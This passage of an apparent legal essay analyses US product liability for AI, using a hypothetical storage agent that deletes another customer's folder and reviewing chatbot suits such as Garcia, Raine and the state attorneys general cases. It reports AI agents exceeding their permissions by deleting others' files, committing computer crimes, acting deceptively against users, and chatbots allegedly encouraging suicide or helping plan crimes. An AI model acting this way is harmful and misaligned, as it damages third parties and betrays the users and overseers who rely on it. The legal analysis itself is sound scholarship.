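Unlike mirrors, confirmation steps are prone to the "alert fatigue" Herbosch describes, in which people who have to dismiss warnings all day stop reading them. If users approved deletions without looking and the step prevented less than 40% of the losses, it would no longer be worth the $400,000 a year it costs.

The stranger could also propose an output filter, a separate program that checks each command before it runs and could block any attempt to delete files outside the customer's own folders. This is probably the easiest alternative design to prove, because an expert can feed the recorded command into the filter and see whether it is blocked. Similarly, people suing over chatbots suggest hard refusals for content about self-harm, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

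Narrower permissions would have much the same effect, because the agent would never have access to anyone else's files. But the company that built the agent, or the one that runs the server, may have set the permissions, and the model's developer would argue that the model itself was not defective. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that sells only the model, to any customer, has a better defence than one that helped design the storage agent.

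Different training is much harder to prove as an alternative design. The stranger's expert would have to show that a retrained model would have left the folder alone without making worse mistakes elsewhere. That could require access to the developer's data and a great deal of computing power. Ramakrishnan thinks that asking a jury about "an alternative design" in such a case is either confusing or a roundabout way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan also quotes Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who disagrees and thinks that decisions about cleaning data and testing models can themselves support a product liability claim. Sharkey's view seems workable where the stranger can identify a particular decision, such as training the agent only on servers with a single user.

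Using another released model as the alternative design can avoid some of this speculation. If the developer's previous model, or a competitor's, asked before deleting and was on sale at the time, that design was plainly feasible. A model released afterwards is less useful because federal courts generally exclude later improvements as proof that the earlier design was defective, although California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a strict liability case in 1974.

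### When the safer model can do less

An agent that cannot delete anything would have saved the folder, but it could not have freed any storage. Herbosch notes that an alternative can even be a product without AI, but that it may not be a reasonable one if it lacks the advantages people wanted from the AI. Lost capability therefore counts against a safer model but does not by itself rule it out as an alternative.

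Suppose an older version of the model wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 tasks but cannot finish 5% of its tasks. Over 2 million tasks, it would prevent 180 wrongful deletions that would have cost $900,000, but leave 100,000 tasks unfinished. The older version is a reasonable alternative if each unfinished task costs customers less than $9. It would qualify if a person could do each one in two minutes for $2, a total of $200,000, but not if each cost $20, a total of $2 million.

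Sometimes nobody knows how to build a safer model that is still useful. Courts have refused to call cigarettes or handguns defectively designed when no reasonable alternative existed, and Henderson and colleagues defend that refusal. Some members of the American Law Institute wanted an exception for very dangerous products with little use, such as some toys, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to fit that exception. So under the Third Restatement's design test, a behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent does not make a model's design defective. Weil finds the same gap in negligence.

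### One failure among millions of correct outputs

When a failure is rare, the stranger will find it harder to prove a defect under both of the main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, millions of good results are evidence that the agent is about as safe as people expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's total risk against its benefits. The good results count as benefits, and a single deleted folder is little evidence of the total risk.

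The alternative must also make the agent safer overall. Tobriner discusses a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but increased injuries in more common kinds of accident. Similarly, retraining a model to stop it from deleting neighbours' folders could make it worse at recognising files its own user needs.

Testing also has limits. Herbosch writes that the victim of a self-driving car crash would need to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for that scenario. One more test might be easy to run, but there are innumerable scenarios and nobody knows beforehand which will matter. The deleted folder is an easier case than most, because a shared server is an ordinary place to run a storage agent and the simpler safeguards work even if the developer didn't predict the exact mistake.

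### Who has to prove it in California

*Barker v. Lull* arose from a 1970 accident at a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The regular operator of a high-lift loader stayed away because he thought the day's lifts were too dangerous for the machine. Ray Barker, who had little experience, took his place. When the load began to tip on sloping ground, other workers shouted at Barker to jump, and a piece of falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away.

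Barker's expert said the loader should have had outriggers, arms that extend to the ground to steady it. The manufacturer's witnesses replied that no competing loader of similar height had them and that Barker had misused the machine. The jury found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court reversed, because the trial judge had told the jury that the design must be unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use". Under Tobriner's opinion, a design is defective if it fails either of two tests:

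- The product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The design caused the injury, and the manufacturer cannot prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

Under the second test, the stranger would have to show only that the agent's design caused the loss. The developer would then have to prove that letting the agent delete files without asking did more good than harm, given how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would be. Tobriner shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer because it has most of this information.

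The burden of proof could decide the case, because the value of the confirmation step depends on an error rate that the stranger does not know. In a state where the victim must prove the defect, the stranger may lose for not knowing the rate. In California, a developer that had never measured it would have trouble defending its design. Product liability there gives developers some reason to measure the rate, although a bad result would help the stranger.

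Most states are less generous to victims. Minnesota is a partial exception because, as Steenson notes, its Supreme Court lets victims bring a case without proving a feasible alternative. California itself has narrowed the consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), its Supreme Court confined the test to cases where users' everyday experience lets them judge how safe the product should have been. People know from experience that a car should not explode at a traffic light. A court could well decide that they do not yet know how an AI agent should behave on a shared server. It could also decide that they need no technical knowledge to expect an agent to leave other people's property alone.

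The second view would help the 40 victims. The developer could prove that its design, with the confirmation step, is worth the remaining risk, but that would not matter if the agent had still behaved less safely than ordinary users expect.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

The malfunction doctrine, in Section 3 of the Third Restatement, can avoid some of these problems by letting a jury infer a defect without identifying a specific one. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and must not have resulted solely from something else, such as misuse or damage after the sale. Henderson and colleagues explain that courts mostly use the doctrine when a manufacturing defect has destroyed the product and the evidence with it, but that it can apply to design defects too.

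An agent's mistake can also be hard to reproduce as evidence, because the same request may produce a different result the next day and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anybody sues. The stranger whose files were deleted would argue that sound storage software does not delete other customers' files. The developer would look for another cause, such as a careless instruction from the firm or one planted by a rival, and point out that the server's permissions allowed the deletion.

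In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that the malfunction doctrine would go too far if applied to AI. Under the Third Restatement's logic, a product malfunctions when it departs from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag that inflates exactly when its sensors tell it to has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. AI safety measures typically have goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from the developer's intention, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

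The storage figures suggest that this tax would not always discourage safety. A developer that left out the confirmation step could owe its 200 victims $1 million for a defective design. If it included the step, it would spend $400,000 on it and, under strict liability, owe the remaining 40 victims $200,000, so it would still save $400,000. The tax discourages safety when victims cannot prove that leaving out a safeguard was a defect, because a developer that leaves out the step then pays nothing, while one that includes it pays $600,000. Geistfeld has identified a real danger, since the causes of rare failures are the hardest to prove.

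Geistfeld would return to what he regards as the original meaning of section 402A, under which a product malfunctions when it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect perfection, so not every failure would count as a malfunction. This is fair to a customer who reads the warning and chooses to use the agent anyway, but less fair to a stranger who received no warning and no benefit.

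### What the developer knew, and when

Developers can also argue that their product was as safe as the state of the art allowed. Under the Third Restatement, the risk must have been foreseeable and the safer alternative available at the time of sale. This defence is strong against a claim that the developer should have trained the model differently, if nobody knew how at the time, but weak against a claim about file permissions, because computers have had them for decades.

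Tobriner allows a California jury to judge a design with hindsight, so a developer may be liable for a danger it did not foresee. But the state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, refers to a safer design that was feasible "at the time of manufacture". That time is hard to determine for a model that customers use over the internet and the developer keeps changing. If each update counts as a new product, the developer has to keep up with the state of the art for as long as it offers the service.

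The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for state legislatures that would limit the state-of-the-art defence. Under the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), courts would consider the state of the art, but following it would not be enough if the developer had neglected certain practices, including requiring approval for each action when a person directs the model interactively. A control that is impractical in real use, such as a confirmation step that everybody clicks through, would not necessarily protect the developer either.

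A developer may learn of a dangerous behaviour only after thousands of customers have the agent. Section 10 of the Third Restatement then requires a warning if a reasonable seller would give one. A court considers whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on what it tells them;
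- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble.

Not all states go this far. Steenson reports that Minnesota recognises a continuing duty only in special cases, such as one in which Goodyear had kept selling tyres for a type of wheel rim that was no longer in production.

A tyre manufacturer may not know who owns its tyres ten years after selling them. The developer of a hosted model has its customers' account details and can contact them all quickly, so it would have little excuse for not warning them after the first few complaints about deleted folders. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who has it.

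The warning would go to the firm using the agent, and the stranger would have to show that the firm would have acted on it. Some courts make this easier with a "heeding presumption", which lets a jury assume that people follow adequate warnings. But a warning before the sale does not always excuse an unsafe design. Under the official commentary to the Third Restatement, the developer must adopt the safer design if it could reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant risk.

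Repairing the agent would protect the stranger better. Under Section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Recalling a hosted model may require only an update, but the law on recalls is still based on the assumption that someone has to return the product for repair.

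### Whether the agent is a product at all

These tests apply only to products. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, includes things such as electricity if they are distributed and used in a similar way, and excludes services. An agent that a firm rents by the month over the internet has something in common with both electricity and a cleaning service, so it is unclear whether it counts as a product.

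Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether software counts as a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product. In litigation over social media's harm to young people, a federal court in California accepted in 2023 that some design features of the platforms are products, while a state court there held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims continue. A federal court in Florida has treated a chatbot as a product and, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), rejected the argument that software can never be one.

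*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes the usual approach as feature by feature, which lets a court examine a particular design choice without deciding whether the whole service is a product. This suits the stranger, whose complaint is about a missing confirmation step. It suits a claimant less well if the harm came from the model's words, because a defective feature is then difficult to separate from speech. An article in Lawfare would classify AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Scale is a good reason to want liability, but it does not distinguish products from services, since a bank or a telephone network can also harm millions of people. The Future of Life Institute's bill would settle the matter by declaring the most capable models to be products, even when a developer supplies them as a service.

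The American Law Institute is also addressing the problem through *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project it announced in 2024. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the reporters. The project covers bodily injury and property damage. It will set out principles because, as Geistfeld explained at the time, there were not yet enough court decisions to restate.

Even if every model were a product, product liability would apply only if the developer sold it or distributed it commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes models stolen from a developer's servers, many given away without a commercial motive, and those used only internally. It probably also excludes both sets of incidents from 2026, since neither AISI's tests nor Anthropic's internal work involved a commercial release. If detectives in Philadelphia had believed the false tip and injured an innocent person while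 making an arrest, that person would have had to sue Anthropic for negligence.

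## What courts have decided so far

The lawsuits that test these doctrines mostly involve chatbots that talked to vulnerable people, not agents that deleted files. In nearly all the rulings, the court decided only whether the law would provide a remedy if everything the claimant alleged were true. A defendant raises this question with a motion to dismiss. If the motion fails, the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to end the case for lack of proof (summary judgment), and whatever remains goes to trial. So when a court denies a company's motion to dismiss, it has not found that the company did anything wrong.

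### The Character.AI case

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) summarises her allegations that the chatbot had sexual conversations with the boy and told him it loved him. She also alleges that when he confided that he was thinking of suicide, it told him to "come home" and did not suggest that he seek help. He killed himself soon afterwards.

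Garcia's main claims were negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She also tried to use a written standard, a Florida statute on simulated sex with minors, but the judge put off deciding whether a text conversation could violate it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. She also held that Character Technologies owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

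Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can judge separately because an age check works the same way whatever the chatbot says. It is stronger when the complaint is about the chatbot's words, such as telling a suicidal child to come home. Goldman adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring one. The US Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

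Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, the language model behind the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for what other firms build on its model. But Conway relied on allegations that the model began at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating it into the app. That is close to the Third Restatement's rule on components. A developer that only sells access to its model to anyone who wants it could still argue that it took no substantial part in integration.

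The order never reached an appeals court. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when it loses a motion to dismiss. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the court refused a request for an early appeal. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle. They also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reported that the terms were secret and still needed judges' approval. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway's order.

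### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but the Free Speech Center reports that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Goldman thinks the first part of the ruling is plainly wrong because speech means stringing words together. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes Conway's analysis as cursory.

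They are probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech, but that would not settle the case. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, who points out that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell somebody to commit suicide. Other judges may give the defence more weight than Conway did. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois relied on the First Amendment to reject claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive.

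Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Reports conflict on whether developers have raised this defence in chatbot cases. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots, but Bloomberg Law had reported in February that nobody had yet raised it. None of the chatbot rulings described here depended on it. Developers may be reluctant to raise it because a chatbot composes its own answers, which makes it hard to argue that somebody else provided them.

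Neither defence would help the developer of the storage agent much, because deleting a folder communicates nothing and the agent itself chose which folder to delete.

### ChatGPT in the California courts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence.

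OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that Adam had told the chatbot about years of earlier suicidal thoughts and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages could help either side, because they suggest both that a safeguard was working and that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation.

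In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) is headed "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". But coordination only brings the cases before one judge, and no published ruling appears to have settled whether ChatGPT is a product.

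The number of suits keeps growing. Stan counted more than 20 against OpenAI by June. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more, for a 15-year-old who died by suicide and two people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Google faces a similar claim over its Gemini chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit against that product.

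Other claimants complain of bad medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a case in which a woman's parents say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medication that kept her alive. They argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, which would apply a rule written for people to a chatbot. No court has tested these allegations.

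### People harmed by somebody else's conversations

The people in those cases used the chatbots themselves, so a developer can argue that they ignored its warnings or agreed to its terms. That argument is harder to make against someone who was never part of the conversation.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court, and that Soelberg's estate is suing the company in federal court. The two estates make largely the same legal claims, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state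 proceedings. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). His ruling was procedural and did not decide any of the claims about ChatGPT.

Another claimant, Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, starts with negligent entrustment, which is liability for supplying something to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. This theory fits a hosted chatbot fairly well, because the developer can see how a customer uses it and cut off access. About a week after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge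 Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but it gave her some protection years before she could receive any damages.

The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University most directly tests what a developer owes to strangers. The widow of a man who died there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling has been reported yet.

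OpenAI's argument about warnings has a long history. American law generally does not require people to prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

But that general rule protects bystanders from liability, and the widow alleges that ChatGPT took part. If she is right, the court would have to ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care over the help its product gave. Florida's anthrax decision shows that the state's courts will sometimes require a company to guard against crime. She would still have to show that something in the conversations should have alerted OpenAI, and a person planning a murder may ask many of the same things as a novelist or a worried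 student.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November suit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman kill her husband and get away with it.

### The states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable as well. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas also sued in October, under its consumer protection laws.

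The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. For example, they say the products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. None of these allegations has been proven.

These suits partly avoid the problem of the missing standard because the states are holding OpenAI to its own promises. The states do not have to agree on how safe a chatbot should be if they can prove that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI claimed. They also do not have to prove what caused a particular victim's injury, as the Raines must. However, a developer could escape this kind of claim by promising less.

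The complaints also cover agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against their users' intentions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That count could apply to conduct before any commercial release, which product liability probably doesn't cover.

### False statements about people and prices

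Defamation law has produced rulings sooner. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Google must defend the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she thought ordinary defamation precedents were enough for now, though the case might eventually raise new questions about AI.

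Starbuck also claims, based on the chatbot's own statements, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before any exchange of evidence, that Bard could examine its own programming. The theory is weak because the chatbot could have made up this explanation as it made up the crimes. Google's internal records would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

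OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, at the later stage of summary judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had good reason not to believe the answer and Walters had suffered no loss. She also found no proof of negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. She refused to treat releasing an error-prone system as careless in itself, because that would amount to strict liability. The ruling is a setback for Ramakrishnan's argument that the decision to release a model can be negligent, though it is a weak test of that argument because only one sceptical reader saw the false statement.

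In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal awarded a passenger about C$650 in damages after the airline's chatbot wrongly told them they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The loss was purely financial, but the passenger was the airline's own customer, whereas the stranger who lost the folder has no such relationship with anybody.

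### A jury verdict against Tesla

The most important verdict so far concerns an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on went through a stop sign at the end of a road while the driver, George McGee, was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

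Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. No federal safety standard covered how a driver-assistance system should limit where drivers use it or keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. O'Neill and Damsky report that in June 2025 the judge found enough expert evidence for a jury to conclude that a defect in Autopilot was a substantial factor in the injuries.

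In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame a user for most of an accident and still punish the company whose system made the user's mistake more dangerous. It is less helpful as a guide to cases about general-purpose models, because nobody disputes that a car is a product, and the jury could judge Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot would work without considering how a neural network learned to drive.

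### How jurors might divide the blame

Where no written standard exists, American juries usually decide what was reasonable and how to divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how jurors might do this when an AI system is involved in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the data case, an AI agent deletes business files on a shared server without checking with anyone.

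Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Nguyen and colleagues then told everybody that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants who had started with identical answers about the manuscript reacted in quite different ways:

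| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer. The second increased everybody's share in proportion. The third moved the AI system's whole share to the victim and the user, and then reduced the deployer's share.

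In 71 of the 97 answers (73%) where people had blamed the AI system, they moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user. This figure overstates the problem because it includes people who only scaled up the remaining shares, as American courts commonly do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. After allowing for that, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Those 26 are about 7% of all the answers in the analysis, so most verdicts would not change in this way, but a victim who loses 15 percentage points of compensation loses a lot of money.

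The data case is unfavourable to the stranger. Participants assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault, which would reduce a $5,000 award to about $2,950. In some states, a victim who is at least 50% at fault recovers nothing, and 17 of the 51 answers in one group put the victim's share between 50% and 70%. But the victim in the experiment was more careless than the stranger, having managed the server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

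The last part of the experiment tested whether people would adjust the facts to get a victim compensated. Participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on compensation, and a calculator showed them the resulting compensation. They rarely took advantage of this, with only 10 of 258 answers crossing the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The four rules together made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect.

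Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would help when jurors put too much blame on a user who cannot pay, but not when they blame the victim. Unlike jurors at a trial, the experiment's participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, without hearing lawyers argue over the evidence or discussing it with other jurors.

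### The missing rulings

None of the chatbot rulings described above comes from an appeals court. The closest appellate authority is *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), which concerned simpler software. Georgia's Supreme Court revived a suit by people hurt in a crash involving a driver who had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. O'Neill and Damsky explain that the court required reasonable care in choosing a design, even when the foreseeable danger comes from how people use the product. That supports claims over misuse of a chatbot, but the filter worked as its programmers intended. No appeals court has yet decided whether the same duty covers behaviour that a model learned in training.

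People who never used the system have also sued, but no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable to Adams's estate, Jane Doe or the Florida widow. Benavides's estate and Angulo won as bystanders, but in that case a human driver was at the wheel. The storage agent's user was not doing anything comparable when the agent deleted the folder. Iowa's count on autonomous agents comes closest to that situation, but the claimant is a state, and a win would not necessarily compensate anyone for lost files.

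## Whether obeying a written standard protects the maker

A developer facing one of these lawsuits may be able to show that it broke no rule because it published the safety framework that California requires, followed it, and reported its incidents on time. In American tort law this helps less than the developer might hope, because courts treat obeying a safety rule quite differently from breaking one.

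### Breaking a rule and obeying one

Breaking a safety statute can prove negligence by itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. Under *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on physical harm, an unexcused violation is negligence if the statute is designed to prevent that type of accident and the victim belongs to the class it protects. The claimant need not compare the cost of a precaution with the risk, because the legislature has already decided what care requires. The five excuses include a careful attempt to comply and a situation in which obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.

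Section 4 of the Restatement on product liability applies the same approach to designs and warnings. A product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule aims to reduce. A product that complies can still be defective, though the jury may take its compliance into account. Suppose a regulation sets a minimum stability for filing cabinets. If a cabinet fails the test and tips over onto somebody, its design is defective, which leaves little to dispute. If it passes and tips over anyway, the victim can still argue that it needed a wider base. If it cuts somebody's hand, the test result is irrelevant because the rule aims to prevent tipping.

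The Institute kept the courts' traditional rule, although critics of the tort system wanted compliance to count for more. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article on the new Restatement, supports keeping the rule and explains that courts regard safety standards as minimums. For example, a regulator that bans the weakest brakes has not decided that all other brakes are good enough.

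Standards tend to lag behind the products they cover. James Owens, writing as deputy head of NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, said that "regulations must necessarily follow technological maturity", because the agency cannot write a repeatable test for a design that is still changing. Owens also wrote that the federal standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. A car can therefore meet all of them and still have a dangerous feature that none of them covers.

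Compliance can occasionally decide a case. The official commentary to section 4 lets a court rule that a product is not defective if the regulation is recent, addresses the exact issue in dispute, and came from a thorough, expert process. If the maker misled the agency, its compliance counts for little or nothing. A maker has a better argument when the law left it no choice, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes a defence for defects that result from obeying a mandatory requirement.

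### When a federal standard blocks the claim

Compliance protects a maker completely when federal law preempts, or displaces, the state tort claim. The federal vehicle safety statute appears to rule out preemption. Under its saving clause, 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), complying with a federal vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", which includes most of tort law. Another clause bars states from setting their own standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, unless the two are identical.

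Alexis Geier tested the saving clause after her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. The federal standard for that year required "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some of each manufacturer's cars, and Honda had complied. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four.

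The majority agreed that the saving clause prevents a manufacturer from using compliance as an automatic defence. For example, if the federal standard set only a minimum for braking, somebody could still claim that a car should have had antilock brakes. But the clause does not save a claim that conflicts with the purpose of the federal standard. The Department of Transportation had sought a mix of restraints, starting with 10% of new cars, so that it could compare them while costs fell and the public got used to them. It feared a backlash like the one against an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. A rule that cars like Geier's needed airbags would have defeated that plan.

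The department also worried that airbags could injure people, especially children, sitting out of position. Owens writes that early airbags did kill or seriously injure people who sat too close to the steering wheel, many of them women. These risks are a good reason for courts to respect a regulator's decision to keep several options open, because a jury that hears from someone an airbag would have saved does not hear from the people airbags in other cars would have hurt.

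The Court limited this protection eleven years later. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash in a Mazda minivan. Her rear aisle seat had only a lap belt, and two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard allowed either type of belt in her seat, but the U.S. Supreme Court let the family sue in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). All eight justices who took part agreed on the result.

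This time the department had not wanted a mix. It thought the better belts were safer and had declined to require them in those seats mainly because of their cost. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the majority opinion in both cases, noted that many or most federal safety rules reflect some judgment about cost, and that if such a judgment were enough to block a lawsuit, all of those rules would be treated as maximum standards instead of minimum ones.

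Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but would have relied on the saving clause alone. He complained that the only difference between the two cases was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. His complaint has merit, because a manufacturer could not have told from the wording of the standard which of its choices would protect it. In both cases the Court gave weight to the government's explanation of the standard's purpose. A future AI regulator could therefore affect developers' liability considerably by explaining why it allows a choice.

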